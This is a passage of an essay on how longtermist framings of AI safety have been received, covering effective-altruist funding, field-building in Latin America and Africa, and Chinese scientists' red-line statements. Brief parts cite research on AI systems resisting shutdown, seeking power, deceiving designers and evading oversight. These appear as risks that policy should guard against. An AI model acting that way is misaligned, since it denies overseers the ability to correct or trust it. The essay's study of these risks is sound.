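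AI safety had hardly any profession to overrule, so Open Philanthropy paid to build one. An interviewee conceded that critics had "rightly criticized us for not having a professional background". Another described the expected values behind longtermism as "kind of like magic numbers", and a fellow of Bostrom's institute hoped the whole thing was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult". A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the movement's leaders had shifted their focus towards existential risk and left some members behind.

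Taillandier and colleagues explain effective altruism's shift from poverty to AI as the result of disputes within the movement rather than a logical consequence of its philosophy. They agree with Crary that effective altruists reinforce existing social and market power. But they also see something egalitarian in the movement, because it tells donors on ordinary incomes to work out for themselves what deserves funding. Someone who read only Bostrom and MacAskill could easily miss this.

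### Does it matter who paid?

An argument's funding does not determine whether it is sound. In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan complained that philosophers' objections were "at least as much ad hominem as substantive". He was defending the campaign against poverty, but his complaint also applies to some writing about longtermism. Crary avoids the plain version of this mistake. She says that money is no sign of a good idea, uses money to explain why a bad idea spread, and argues separately that the ethics fails.

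Funding affects how much weight agreement deserves. If donors support people who think AI could end humanity and pass over people who doubt it, an outsider learns little from the number of institutes that share the worry. A machine-learning researcher in Lyon who cannot check every argument has good reason to discount a consensus among grant recipients. She has less reason to discount the answers of the thousands of people who took the AI Impacts survey, since most of them presumably do not live on such grants.

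The claim that longtermists provide cover for AI companies has some support. Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI when it was a non-profit, and Musk and Altman both praised Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. But the Future of Life Institute, which Crary cites as an example of billionaire funding, published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing new AI models, and that seems inconsistent with protecting the industry. Crary also says that AI leaders have moved from fearing extinction to celebrating acceleration during Donald Trump's second term, which, if true, suggests they don't need longtermists to provide cover.

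Crary's case rests partly on her doubt that language models are on the way to AGI. She thinks AGI would require agency, the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. But by the time she spoke, companies were already using such models as agents to carry out long software tasks, and a system can do a good deal of damage without that kind of agency.

### The charge of neglecting the poor

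Critics most often cite Beckstead's remark about saving lives in rich countries. According to Crary, he has since added a note to the thesis. In it, he denies thinking that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and says that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. She replies that he has not given up the reasoning behind the remark, and the note does not retract that reasoning.

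Effective altruists have also kept giving to the poor. GiveWell claimed to have directed more than $140 million to effective charities in 2018, well after Karnofsky changed his mind about AI. Sandberg defends this as moral hedging, in which people split their efforts between the causes that might matter most so that some of the work does good whichever moral theory is right. But longtermists can't dismiss the charge entirely, because their own calculation implies that a donor should move money from bednets to AI. Peter Singer, whose arguments inspired the movement, did not accept that conclusion. He wrote that helping people out of poverty and into school is as likely as almost anything to improve the long-term future, and would be worth doing anyway.

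The dispute is sharper over climate change. Crary is appalled by MacAskill's guess that some people would survive fifteen degrees of warming, and by the habit of asking whether a disaster would kill everyone when it is already killing people who did little to cause it. A longtermist can fairly reply that ranking a danger second does not mean ignoring it, but that may be little reassurance to a researcher in a country that is losing its harvests.

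Crary would still object if effective altruists put all their money back into bednets. She thinks they cannot properly see injustice, because they compare outcomes from an abstract viewpoint and people can recognise injustice only by knowing its history. Jeff Sebo and Singer reply that effective altruists can in principle evaluate social movements or use qualitative evidence. Crary says the abstract method rules this out. She overstates the point, since she quotes MacAskill calling the likely effect of warming on poor farming countries a "colossal injustice". Her better complaint is that he then sets aside the question of what to do about it.

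The philosopher Richard Chappell responds to the critics in his *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, a collection of essays that Crary co-edited. He objects that the contributors list harms from effective altruism, chiefly to activists who now find it harder to win grants, but never seriously weigh them against the gains to others. Someone who thinks a campaign for land rights would do more for a Kenyan village than bednets needs to compare the two, in numbers or in some other way.

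## How has the framing been received in Africa and Latin America?

People in Africa and Latin America have their own objections to longtermism, many of them different from those that European and American critics often raise on behalf of people in poor countries. A good number of these objectors work on AI safety. Most of the evidence is testimony in forum posts, fundraising pages and event reports from organisers who want the field to grow. There are also several research papers, mostly by African authors. None of this evidence measures what typical machine-learning researchers in either region think.

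### Condor Camp before and after the FTX collapse

Condor Camp was a residential programme that brought Brazilian university students together to discuss existential risks, in the hope that some would go on to work on them. In 2023 Renan Araujo, a Brazilian who had worked on the programme, wrote an account of how AI safety field-building had changed in low- and middle-income countries over the previous year. The account is one organiser's quickly written testimony, though Araujo had also talked to dozens of people running similar projects elsewhere. Araujo warned that it lumps together very different countries.

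Until November 2022, money was fairly easy to get, and funders were willing to support experimental projects in new places. Organisers mostly presented AI in longtermist terms. They talked about future generations and caring in proportion to the number of people affected, and they grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear weapons. Artificial general intelligence still sounded strange to most people, so organisers often had to introduce it through more familiar effective-altruist themes.

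This framing invited comparison with present problems, which are much more obviously urgent in countries like Brazil. Araujo recalls that many organisers "felt somewhat aversive reactions" to talk of future generations when they worked on the ground. The phrase could mean that the organisers disliked such talk themselves or that they sensed their audiences did. Araujo thinks these reactions left people in many projects undecided about AI safety and inclined to present it alongside causes whose relevance was easier to see. Araujo presented it this way more than once with Brazilian students. Another approach was to explain how an unlikely catastrophe would disrupt things people already cared about, as COVID had disrupted schools, health systems and economic growth.

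These organisers had every reason to want the longtermist pitch to work, so their discomfort is better evidence of a problem with it than the same complaint from an opponent would be. However, Araujo gives no numbers.

The second phase began when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its funding disappeared, and other grantmakers temporarily slowed down. Scandals over racism and sexual harassment involving prominent people in the community followed. Araujo observed that a link to a prestigious university helped little if the first search result for someone's name was awful. Araujo wrote two memos urging caution, one on building longtermism in Brazil and the other on slowing AI safety field-building worldwide.

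Araujo reports that during this period, professors and other experts in places such as Brazil, India and Mexico were warning newcomers, including Condor Camp participants, that AI safety work resembled a doomsday cult and lacked rigour. Araujo calls this anecdotal and thinks it put some people off. There is no count of the professors or students involved, and no evidence of whether the professors had heard a longtermist argument, read about FTX or looked at the technical research. Their criticisms were of the community and the quality of its work, and don't show that they rejected the idea of caring about future generations.

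Financial pressure also drove organisers away. Araujo writes that young organisers in poorer countries more often help pay their families' bills and feel they have few chances to build a career. When a grant was delayed for months, some had moved on by the time it came, and others were unwilling to return to such unstable work. A funder looking only at the number of surviving projects could easily mistake these losses for a lack of interest in AI risk.

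The third phase started in March 2023, as ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute's open letter made AI a mainstream subject. Geoffrey Hinton's warnings reached Brazil's national news. Araujo found people much more receptive, even to extreme scenarios, and Condor Camp shifted its focus towards AI safety. AI safety was also becoming less closely tied to effective altruism. Araujo now worried that careless organisers would make a poor first impression on people who had plenty of other groups to listen to.

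Funding, scandals, public attention and the technology itself all changed within a few months, so the account can't show that dropping talk of future generations helped AI safety in Brazil. Someone who had dismissed the subject in 2022 might have listened in 2023 only because they had used ChatGPT.

### What Latin American organisers did next

Open Philanthropy still described its funding for Condor Camp in terms of existential risk. Its *Condor Camp summer program for Brazilian students 2024* records a grant of $652,465 for students "to discuss topics related to existential risk". Open Philanthropy used the same phrase for a separate grant of $301,197.

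Some Brazilian institutions were happy to be associated with the camp. FGV, a Brazilian university, published a favourable report on its students' participation in an edition of the camp that focused on AI safety. It listed at least seven students, and two earlier participants who had returned as a mentor and a facilitator. The students also went to a Latin American effective altruism conference, where the university said they met people who had dedicated their lives to humanity's most pressing problems. The report partly offsets the professors' warnings, although universities tend to publicise their students' achievements.

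José Pedro Faustino, a mathematics and computer science student at the University of São Paulo, recalls on the page *Contributors* that he first heard about AI safety at Condor Camp. He then won a grant to study deep learning, and created and taught a programme for the camp's alumni. Thirty students took part in a December 2023 hackathon in Ribeirão Preto, in the state of São Paulo. *Unlocking Careers in AI Safety through Event Methodology*, written by the organisers, lists the event's aims as discussing AI's existential risks and spreading effective altruism. Such cases show that the package can attract people, but give no information about the students who saw the poster and stayed away.

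impactRIO, a student group in Rio de Janeiro, began in July 2023 with support from effective altruists. It deliberately put AI safety first, partly because the organisers expected more students to engage with it. The group also ran effective altruism meetups, but sometimes cancelled them because of extreme weather or because too few people were willing to attend or give a talk. According to its president, 26 people had completed at least one of its courses by mid-2024, and nine had changed their career plans to work on AI safety. This is a high rate, but among people who were already curious enough to take a course.

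The group's university then objected to its existence and withdrew all support. The president explained that the organisers had assumed university staff would pass information on to the people who needed to approve the group, so the decision may not have been a rejection of the subject. The president could name only about five Brazilian researchers working full-time on AI safety. A talented student who wanted to switch to the field would probably not find a supervisor at the university, whatever reasons the organisers gave for switching.

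Condor Camp and the AI Futures Fellowship at ITAM, a university in Mexico City, have since wound down. *Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a later survey, calls them the region's two best-known programmes and finds that the region has routes into the field but few lasting institutions. It also proposes a different framing, disempowerment, which would treat the fear of superintelligence and the fear of losing national sovereignty as the same worry over different periods of time.

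The idea is attractive because a Brazilian official and a Californian researcher could both accept it. But the two fears may need different remedies, even though the same word describes both. A government that depends on a foreign AI company can change its laws or switch suppliers, whereas nobody could vote out a superintelligence that had taken control. A country that fears dependence might also build powerful AI of its own, which would worry many AI safety researchers.

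Newer groups have distanced themselves from the longtermist framing to different degrees. The Latin American Network for AI Safety (LANAIS) launched in June 2025 to give the region a presence "with its own voice". Its website describes AI safety as making AI technologies "safe, fair, and transparent", terms that an AI ethicist with no interest in the far future could use. Its board includes people from Chile, Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Ecuador. Two of the Brazilians, João Lucas Duim and Juan Belieni, had also appeared in FGV's report on Condor Camp, so at least these two participants stayed in the field as its public description became broader.

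Another group, ORCG, uses the label "global catastrophic risks". In *2024* (2024), it reports contact with Mexico's national university, UNAM, among other institutions. In *Running two AI Safety hackathon hubs in Mexico* (August 2026), Montalvo, Valdivia and colleagues describe their aim as working on problems relevant to Mexico and the wider Global South, a common name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

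The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) has kept closer ties to effective altruism. According to BAISH, its sister project at the University of Buenos Aires lists existential risks among its research topics. In *Help the Argentinian AI safety community grow*, BAISH says it helped pay for a 16-person Argentinian delegation to an effective altruism conference in London in May 2026. BAISH has almost 500 subscribers to its events page and 16 volunteers. So a group in Argentina does not seem to need distance from the movement to succeed, though BAISH's ties may have kept some people away.

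Apart Research held an AI safety hackathon in 2026 for Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region, and a shortage of organisers' time limited the event at its site in Bogotá, Colombia. The site's organiser reports in *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety* that 179 people applied and that the event cost only $104 per participant. Of the 33 people who came on the first day, 25 submitted a report, and most of those 25 had no previous experience of AI safety research. The organiser also reports that Colombian teams took all three winning places reserved for Latin America.

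Many Colombian students were evidently willing to try AI safety research when somebody offered it nearby. But applying to a hackathon shows only a willingness to spend a weekend on the problem. The applicants may have been interested in the prizes, the company or improving their CVs, and nobody asked them what they thought about future generations.

### What a Nigerian organiser hears

When Anthonio Oladimeji tells people about leading AI safety work in Nigeria, they usually pause politely, as if to ask whether the work is really AI safety. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, Oladimeji (2026) argues that it is. Oladimeji lives in Ibadan, works on language technology for Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English speakers, and holds an appointment with the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency.

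Oladimeji makes three arguments in the post. First, companies train models on mostly Western text and on ratings by mostly Western workers, so a model may misread how people in West Africa talk about mental distress or good behaviour. Second, weak regulators and governments with authoritarian habits could let human oversight of AI erode gradually, which Oladimeji considers a neglected route to catastrophe. Third, officials are now negotiating international rules that could last for decades, while African delegations have little technical support and almost no exposure to AI safety.

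Oladimeji also helps run courses on alignment and catastrophic risk for Nigerian researchers, policymakers and practitioners. Most participants are new to these ideas and consistently ask "why has nobody brought this to us?", which sounds enthusiastic.

In the discussion below the post, however, Oladimeji describes a colder reception. A Canadian reader had recommended an essay in which Anton Leicht, the Berlin doctoral student, argues that middle-sized powers should approach AI safety through their national interests. Oladimeji largely agreed, reporting that in conversations with Nigerian officials the language of existential risk "lands poorly" because it sounds abstract, Western and like somebody else's problem. The officials respond at once to talk of economic sovereignty. They fear that the value of Nigerian labour, data and creativity will go to San Francisco, leaving Nigeria with the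 disruption, which Oladimeji compares to a second economic colonisation.

The two reports are compatible. People who join a course on AI safety have already shown interest and have several weeks to follow the argument, while an official in a meeting has neither the interest nor the time. It's also possible that the officials believe the danger is real but see nothing Nigeria can do about it. The evidence is again one organiser's impression, and it concerns the term "existential risk", which someone can use without being a longtermist.

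Oladimeji wants to keep both approaches, because a Nigerian official who understands misuse and failures of oversight can protect Nigerians and also contribute more to international negotiations. Oladimeji disagrees with Leicht about where countries are starting from. Canada and Britain already have institutions through which to pursue a national interest in AI, while Nigeria first has to gain a place in international negotiations.

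Other replies were mainly practical. One reader pointed to several African AI safety groups, including a centre Oladimeji had not heard of, and Oladimeji concluded that the field in Africa was "more alive than it appears". The original claim that the people doing such work could be counted on two hands may have been an underestimate. Another reader wanted developers to train new models on more diverse cultures from the start. Oladimeji agreed but noted that most research groups in poorer countries could not afford the computing.

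### Health, family and the year 2500

Batungwanayo and Martin, two South African university students, wrote in 2023 that they came to effective altruism because of its work on global health and development, which addressed problems their own relatives and neighbours lived with. After joining, they noticed how much attention went to existential risks, particularly AI, and to animal welfare. They accepted that AI alignment was a critical concern, but wrote that the messaging around it did not address the immediate challenges Africans face, and that concentrating on existential risk could make poverty and education seem less urgent.

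Their two further reasons were Ubuntu and the "black tax". They describe Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition, as emphasising shared humanity and interconnectedness. The black tax is the money that Black South Africans with an education or a salary are expected to provide for their families and communities. To adopt longtermist priorities, a student with these obligations would have to put strangers in the far future ahead of people who depend on her.

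One of the two helped to organise the effective altruism group at the University of Cape Town. AI safety was hard to promote alongside other student charities, which offered quick, visible results, but the group found an audience among people already interested in AI. Effective Altruism UCT's *The First South African Workshop on AI Safety and Governance* (2023) announced talks at that year's IndabaX, a South African machine-learning meeting, including an introduction to technical safety research and an overview of African work in the field.

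A commenter challenged Batungwanayo and Martin for suggesting that effective altruism had once been about health and was now about "crazy ideas", and pointed out that Western critics often accuse it of caring too much about immediate results. The commenter also objected to an article by Peter Singer that the students had listed as a source, because it linked to a warning about longtermism by Émile Torres, whom the commenter did not consider credible. The link brought Torres's warning into an African discussion that was mostly about poverty. The students thanked the commenter and stood by their experience.

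Hadiya Usman, who works in northern Nigeria, thinks the choice between urgent and existential problems is partly false. In *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety* (2026), she describes translating an AI safety flyer, meant for fourteen-year-olds in a school corridor, into Hausa, which has more than 60 million native speakers. "Deepfake" needed a whole sentence. "Prompt", in the sense of an instruction to an AI system, had no equivalent, which made it hard to explain anything that depended on it.

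Usman argues that companies that test their systems for dangerous behaviour only in English will miss failures that occur in Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. She says this harms people now and leaves gaps in the safeguards that would matter most in a disaster, such as a biological attack in northern Nigeria, where the response would depend on Hausa-speaking health workers whom communities already trust. Usman works for New Incentives, which encourages childhood vaccination with small cash payments and which GiveWell recommends. She came to AI safety from the movement's global health side and has kept her health work.

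Adebayo Mubarak, unusually, found longtermism itself appealing. In *Longtermism and Global AI Governance*, Mubarak (2025) recalls reading MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and joining discussions with effective altruists in Nigeria. The idea that present actions could shape the lives of people we will never meet seemed especially powerful to Mubarak in a country whose institutions struggle to plan even ten years ahead. Mubarak wrote the essay for a competition about *Essays on Longtermism*, which probably attracted people who liked the subject, but the essay is still some evidence that longtermism can appeal to people in poor countries.

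Mubarak wants longtermists to train African officials in AI policy, to build concern for later generations into bodies such as the African Union, and to give poorer countries a real part in setting international standards. Mubarak anticipates the objection that the money would do more good near the leading AI companies, and concedes that those companies matter most if a misaligned AI appears tomorrow, but argues that if AI changes society gradually, the question of who benefits and who governs becomes "just as existential".

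One reader commented that longtermism as effective altruists present it "feels too confined to that intellectual circle" and risks losing touch with reality. The reader added that a philosophy that pushes aside poverty, unemployment and hunger could do harm in the Global South, where people already face these problems. The reader wanted long-term thinking to work "in two time zones at once", the present and the future.

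Mubarak agreed with much of this but replied that the conflict is avoidable, because better education, government and foresight help people today and also prepare a country for advanced AI. Mubarak wrote that nobody can talk about protecting the year 2500 while failing to feed and educate people in 2025, but that institutions built only for 2025 may be too brittle to last.

This is a sensible defence of planning ahead, but a weaker defence of longtermism as Greaves and MacAskill present it. They ask which use of the next dollar has the best effects on the far future. A project can help both present and future people and still do far less for the far future than another use of the money, such as technical research in California. Mubarak also uses "existential" more broadly than usual. An unfair distribution of AI's benefits would normally count as existential only if the damage were both vast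 and permanent. The longtermism that Mubarak and the reader could both accept is milder than the version that led Open Philanthropy to prioritise AI safety.

### African researchers' own case for worrying

Several African researchers have argued for taking catastrophic AI risk seriously while relying little or not at all on longtermism. Many of them belong to the ILINA Program, an African research programme on AI safety. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, is a doctoral student at Cambridge and an affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk there. These researchers' papers therefore show which arguments people who know them well choose to keep, but not how researchers react if they have had no contact with the effective-altruist and longtermist communities.

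*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, December 2024) gives six reasons for concern. Each pairs a powerful technology with an existing weakness.

Companies in rich countries might automate call-centre and computing work they now send abroad, and later use robots to replace cheap manual labour. Countries with frequent wars could suffer deadlier ones as AI weapons spread through foreign suppliers and smugglers. Governments with a history of repression could watch and censor people more cheaply, and courts and civil society there are often too weak to stop them. People might be easier to manipulate where trust in AI is high and education is limited. Systems trained largely on Western material could further marginalise local cultures. An AI whose goals conflict with human values could also kill a great many people.

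Longtermists usually emphasise only the last of these dangers. Abungu and colleagues accept the standard technical account of it, in which a system seeks resources and resists shutdown because doing so helps it reach its goal. They add that mass deaths in the Global South would be particularly unjust if the technology that caused them had mostly benefited richer countries.

They mention future generations once, at the end of this argument. They write that extinction would conflict strongly with the care for future generations found in the traditions of many ethnic communities. They appeal to an inherited duty and don't multiply trillions of lives by small probabilities. Their only reference for this claim is a 1955 work on southern Africa, which is weak evidence for a claim about much of the world. Still, the argument suggests that a researcher can bring in future people without seeming to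 borrow the idea from Oxford longtermists.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025), by Segun, Adams, Abungu and 22 colleagues, defines the field more broadly, listing security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical and existential risks. Most of its examples are current and local: facial recognition in Uganda, altered audio in Kenya's 2022 election, AI-assisted fraud in Ghana, and loan software that disadvantages Black South African women. The paper also treats technological sovereignty as a safety matter, because African governments depend on Chinese and American companies for data centres and cloud services.

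AI safety researchers normally use "loss of control" for an AI system that escapes human control. Segun and colleagues use it in a heading about weapons, and in that section they discuss autonomous drones that harm civilians and the danger that militants in Nigeria or Mali might seize AI-enabled arms. Two people could therefore agree that loss of control is a serious risk but have different events in mind.

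The paper also reports that only 26.8 per cent of the African states assessed showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI, and that none had a dedicated AI safety institute. Segun and colleagues propose creating one for the continent, along with safety tests in more than 25 African languages and a yearly forum at the African Union.

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (early 2026), Ireri, Abungu and colleagues tried to define the most serious risks in a way that fits African countries. OpenAI and Anthropic set their thresholds for catastrophic harm at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ireri and colleagues keep the thousands of deaths or grave injuries but replace the dollar figure with 5 per cent of a country's annual output, or $2 billion for an economy of $40 billion. A disaster of that size could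 wreck a small country but would fall far below the companies' threshold.

This definition does not depend on future generations, and it covers events far short of extinction. It also directs attention to local conditions, such as a power grid or hospital system with no backup, where a fault in an AI system might spread quickly. However, Ireri and colleagues doubt that misalignment poses dangers unique to Africa. They think African conditions are more likely to expose faults that exist everywhere, because systems will encounter situations unlike those in their training. Developers elsewhere would therefore benefit from paying for tests in Africa.

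Other Africans working on AI safety leave extinction out, or at least start elsewhere. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) emphasises bias, electoral interference, data extraction and exposure to climate change. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) reports on a University of Cape Town webinar that set aside "existential threats to humanity" to ask whose safety is at stake in Africa. The speaker, Samuel Segun, included existential risks in the definition in his paper two months later, so starting elsewhere evidently need not mean denying that extinction could happen.

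Counts of existential-safety network members can also mislead, because they include people such as Charles Ikem of PolicyLab Africa, whose stated reason for caring about the subject has nothing to do with extinction. On its profile page *Charles Ikem*, the Future of Life Institute asks him why he cares about "AI existential safety". He answers that he is concerned about injustice caused by automated systems that organisations introduced too early, including in decisions about social benefits, and that he wants people to be able to understand and challenge those systems.

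### Which objections does longtermism provoke?

Four complaints run through these accounts. They have different causes, and dropping longtermism would remove only some of them.

| Objection | Where it appears | Does longtermism provoke it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong priorities: poverty, health and education come first | Batungwanayo and Martin; Araujo's account of Brazil | Partly |
| Wrong speakers: Western institutions define the problem and test the systems | Oladimeji; Usman; Segun and colleagues | No |
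| Wrong philosophy: the far future is too detached from present life | The reader of Mubarak's essay; perhaps the organisers Araujo knew | Yes |
| No local role: only the countries that build advanced AI matter | An assumption that Abungu, Malonza and Adan attack | Indirectly |

Longtermism makes the complaint about priorities much sharper, because ranking AI safety far above bednets threatens vaccination programmes in a way that calling AI one serious problem among many does not. But the complaint would not disappear if people stopped counting future generations, because AI safety could still rank above bednets. A Cape Town student with relatives to support could reasonably resist that ranking too.

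The complaint about who gets to speak has little to do with longtermism. Usman would have lacked a Hausa word for "prompt" even if the field had grown out of consumer protection law. Researchers in San Francisco could also ignore Nigerian evidence while talking only about bias and jobs. As remedies, Oladimeji, Usman, and Segun and colleagues propose money, local institutions and a place in negotiations, and new moral arguments would provide none of these.

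Only the philosophical objection is directly about longtermism, and it is surprisingly rare in these accounts. The clearest example comes from a commenter who wanted to keep long-term thinking and connect it to the present. The professors who spoke of a doomsday cult may have had the philosophy in mind, but Araujo does not say so. By contrast, Crary and Torres treat the philosophy as the main problem.

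Longtermism only partly explains the belief that poorer countries have no part to play. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) found that this belief underlay most research on how to govern catastrophic AI risk, which concentrated on the United States, China and Europe. They cite a 2023 hiring round in which Open Philanthropy preferred policy specialists on the United States, the European Union, Britain and China. The preference makes sense if a funder wants each dollar to have the largest possible effect on the companies building advanced AI. Longtermism makes that effect matter more, but anyone focused on preventing an AI takeover this decade might make the same choice.

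The method can even provide a reason not to train people locally. Araujo worried that the most talented students would have found opportunities abroad anyway, so a camp might make little difference. Some people from poorer countries had been convinced by the safety arguments, emigrated to study, and ended up helping AI companies make their systems more capable.

Abungu and colleagues reply that marginalised countries have more influence than funders suppose. Some could host the computers that train advanced models, and India had already built 18 supercomputers under a national programme. Programmers in these countries can modify powerful openly released models. Many of the workers who rate models' answers during training may also live in these countries, which would give their governments some say over that training. Poorer countries have also influenced international rules by reframing debates,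 as when they argued that public health mattered more than drug patents.

That influence could also make AI more dangerous. Abungu and colleagues consider the possibility that governments in the Global South might decide highly capable AI is essential to their development, much as some had argued that cutting carbon emissions would hold back their growth. Araujo saw the same possibility in Brazil, where presidents on both the left and the right have called environmental protection a luxury for countries that are already rich.

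## How has the framing been received in China, Japan and India?

Several of China's most senior AI scientists have signed warnings that use the phrase "existential risk", which Nigerian officials may hear as somebody else's worry. But in 2023 a Chinese writer on LessWrong called effective altruism "a toxic brand in China". Both can be true, because people can endorse the warnings without joining a movement or giving moral weight to future people. The response in China is a poor guide to Japan and India, where researchers work under different governments and came to AI risk in other ways.

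### Dangerous, and worth building

Yi Zeng is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the founder of the Center for Long-term AI in Beijing. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) report a survey they ran from May to July 2021, before ChatGPT was released. By "strong AI" they meant AI that equals or surpasses humans at everything. They posted 13 questions online, shared them through the messaging service WeChat and received 1,032 valid responses. About 29 per cent of respondents were AI researchers or developers, 27 per cent worked in other natural sciences, 5 per cent worked in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest had other professions. Sixty-three respondents held honours from Chinese AI and computing bodies.

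| View of strong AI | All respondents | Respondents with honours |
|---|---|---|
| People should develop it | 77% | 79% |
| It poses an existential risk to humans | 68% | 72% |
| It can coexist harmoniously with humans | 69% | 69% |

Unless many respondents skipped a question, at least 45 per cent must have said both that strong AI threatens human existence and that people should develop it. A longtermist would find that odd, since hardly any benefit could make up for extinction. But the survey did not ask how likely the catastrophe was, so some respondents may have had a very small chance in mind, or expected people to keep the danger under control.

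Zeng and Sun surveyed volunteers, and people already interested in the question were probably more likely to answer. AI specialists were less convinced of the existential risk than other respondents were. In written answers, people most often worried that strong AI would be uncontrollable, and many also mentioned unemployment and inequality. Zeng and Sun report nothing about effective altruism, longtermism or the value of future generations.

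The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports a spring 2023 survey of 566 people about the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause in AI development. Thirty-three per cent supported some kind of pause, 31 per cent opposed one, and 30 per cent thought it would have no effect. But 91 per cent thought that any large model used in social services should have to follow rules on ethics, safety and governance, as did 81 per cent of the people who worked on large models.

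In the Chinese survey, opponents of the pause said that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, that nobody would really stop, or that large models were overrated. Most of them still wanted rules. Crary uses the Future of Life Institute as her main example of billionaires funding longtermism, but none of the main objections in the survey concerned the institute or its philosophy.

### How Andrew Yao and Yi Zeng came to sign

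Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists the other conveners as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, who is also at Tsinghua. The first dialogue took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, to agree on how to prevent the worst outcomes from AI, "including, but not limited to, human extinction". Zeng's name is also on the resulting statement, according to a reference in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

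FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, and Russell's centre at the University of California ran the meeting together. The organisers were therefore based in one of the places where the longtermist framing developed, but eminent scientists, two of them Chinese, issued the invitation.

The second meeting took place in Beijing in March 2024. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* lists among the participants Huang Tiejun and Hongjiang Zhang, the current and founding chairmen of the Beijing Academy of AI, and Xue Lan, a governance expert at Tsinghua. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five things that no AI system should do:

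- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- unduly increase its own power
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own
- persistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

The signatories also wanted governments and AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Field and colleagues found in their 2025 interviews that leading researchers disagree about whether such red lines are a good idea.

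The Beijing statement gives misuse and loss of control as the reasons for acting. It warns of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes" and never mentions future generations. It also recalls how scientists and governments cooperated during the Cold War to avert nuclear war. Rival governments did so because each wanted its own people to survive, and a Chinese or American official can accept that reason without any view about people in the distant future.

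The reasons reported from later meetings are equally near-term. The Venice statement of September 2024, as quoted by Futurism, warned that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic "for all of humanity". According to IDAIS, the scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on AI systems that deceive people. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories, including Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, expected people with very little technical skill to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. They thought biological misuse would soon follow, and mentioned loss of control as a further challenge.

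A joint statement contains only what all its signatories accept, so they may hold longtermist views that they left out. But the statements show that Chinese and Western scientists could agree on drastic measures without settling how much the far future matters.

The pseudonymous LessWrong writer Lao Mein was more sceptical. *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* warned in April 2023 that Chinese scientists know which phrases Western colleagues want to hear, and that a sentence in a paper does not mean that China's intellectuals take the matter seriously. This is a reasonable warning about a passing remark, but it explains Yao's behaviour poorly, since he helped to found the dialogues and was still signing their statements in 2026. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) adds that Yao, Zeng and Xue are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, founded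 in February 2025. It quotes Yao's warning that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Zeng's statement to the United Nations Security Council that AI poses a risk of human extinction in the short and long term. MIRI wants governments to agree to restrict AI development, so it has an interest in collecting encouraging quotations from China, but these people made their commitments publicly and have reputations to lose.

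### Bostrom's definition without his arithmetic

Zeng has borrowed directly from longtermist writing. In *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, Zeng, Guan and colleagues start from Bostrom's 2013 definition of existential risks by their severity and scope. Under that definition, a risk is existential if it is "crushing" for those affected and reaches across generations. Zeng and colleagues divide scope into the share of humanity affected and the time the world would take to return to normal. An existential risk has the maximum score on both, and on the intensity of the harm.

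Zeng and colleagues report Bostrom's view that existential risks deserve attention even at low probability because the whole future is at stake, but they leave out his calculation of lives saved. They use the definition of existential risk to decide what to forbid.

They find the five Beijing red lines "somewhat ad hoc" and derive their own from three stages of a disaster, in which something triggers a failure, the AI system starts to harm people, and the harm spreads. People can remove likely triggers, react quickly to failures, or hinder the spread. The four resulting red lines forbid AI to evade human oversight, help anyone act against masses of people without their consent, change the operating rules of vital infrastructure without permission, or independently research technologies that do not benefit humanity. The second covers mass surveillance and manipulation, which the Beijing statement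 does not address.

Zeng and colleagues also describe a second way of thinking, which they call "human-AI harmonious symbiosis". It starts from trust in advanced AI, whereas red lines start from distrust. Its advocates try to give AI human values in the hope that it will become a partner and not only a tool. Zeng and colleagues treat the two as complementary, because they want AI systems to have good values and also want external limits in case those values fail. Both ideas would be familiar to a researcher in Berkeley, although the term "harmonious symbiosis" may not be.

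Other Chinese scientists had also read Bostrom. In jskatt's forum thread *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, an analyst at Concordia AI describes an article by Huang Tiejun, Gao Wen and colleagues, who summarised approaches to alignment from *Superintelligence* and admitted that AGI safety had received relatively little attention in China. Huang and Gao both sat on a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI, and Huang also endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, Russell's book on alignment. The analyst adds that many Chinese safety researchers worked on problems such as making systems robust or interpretable, and fewer on specifying the right goals.

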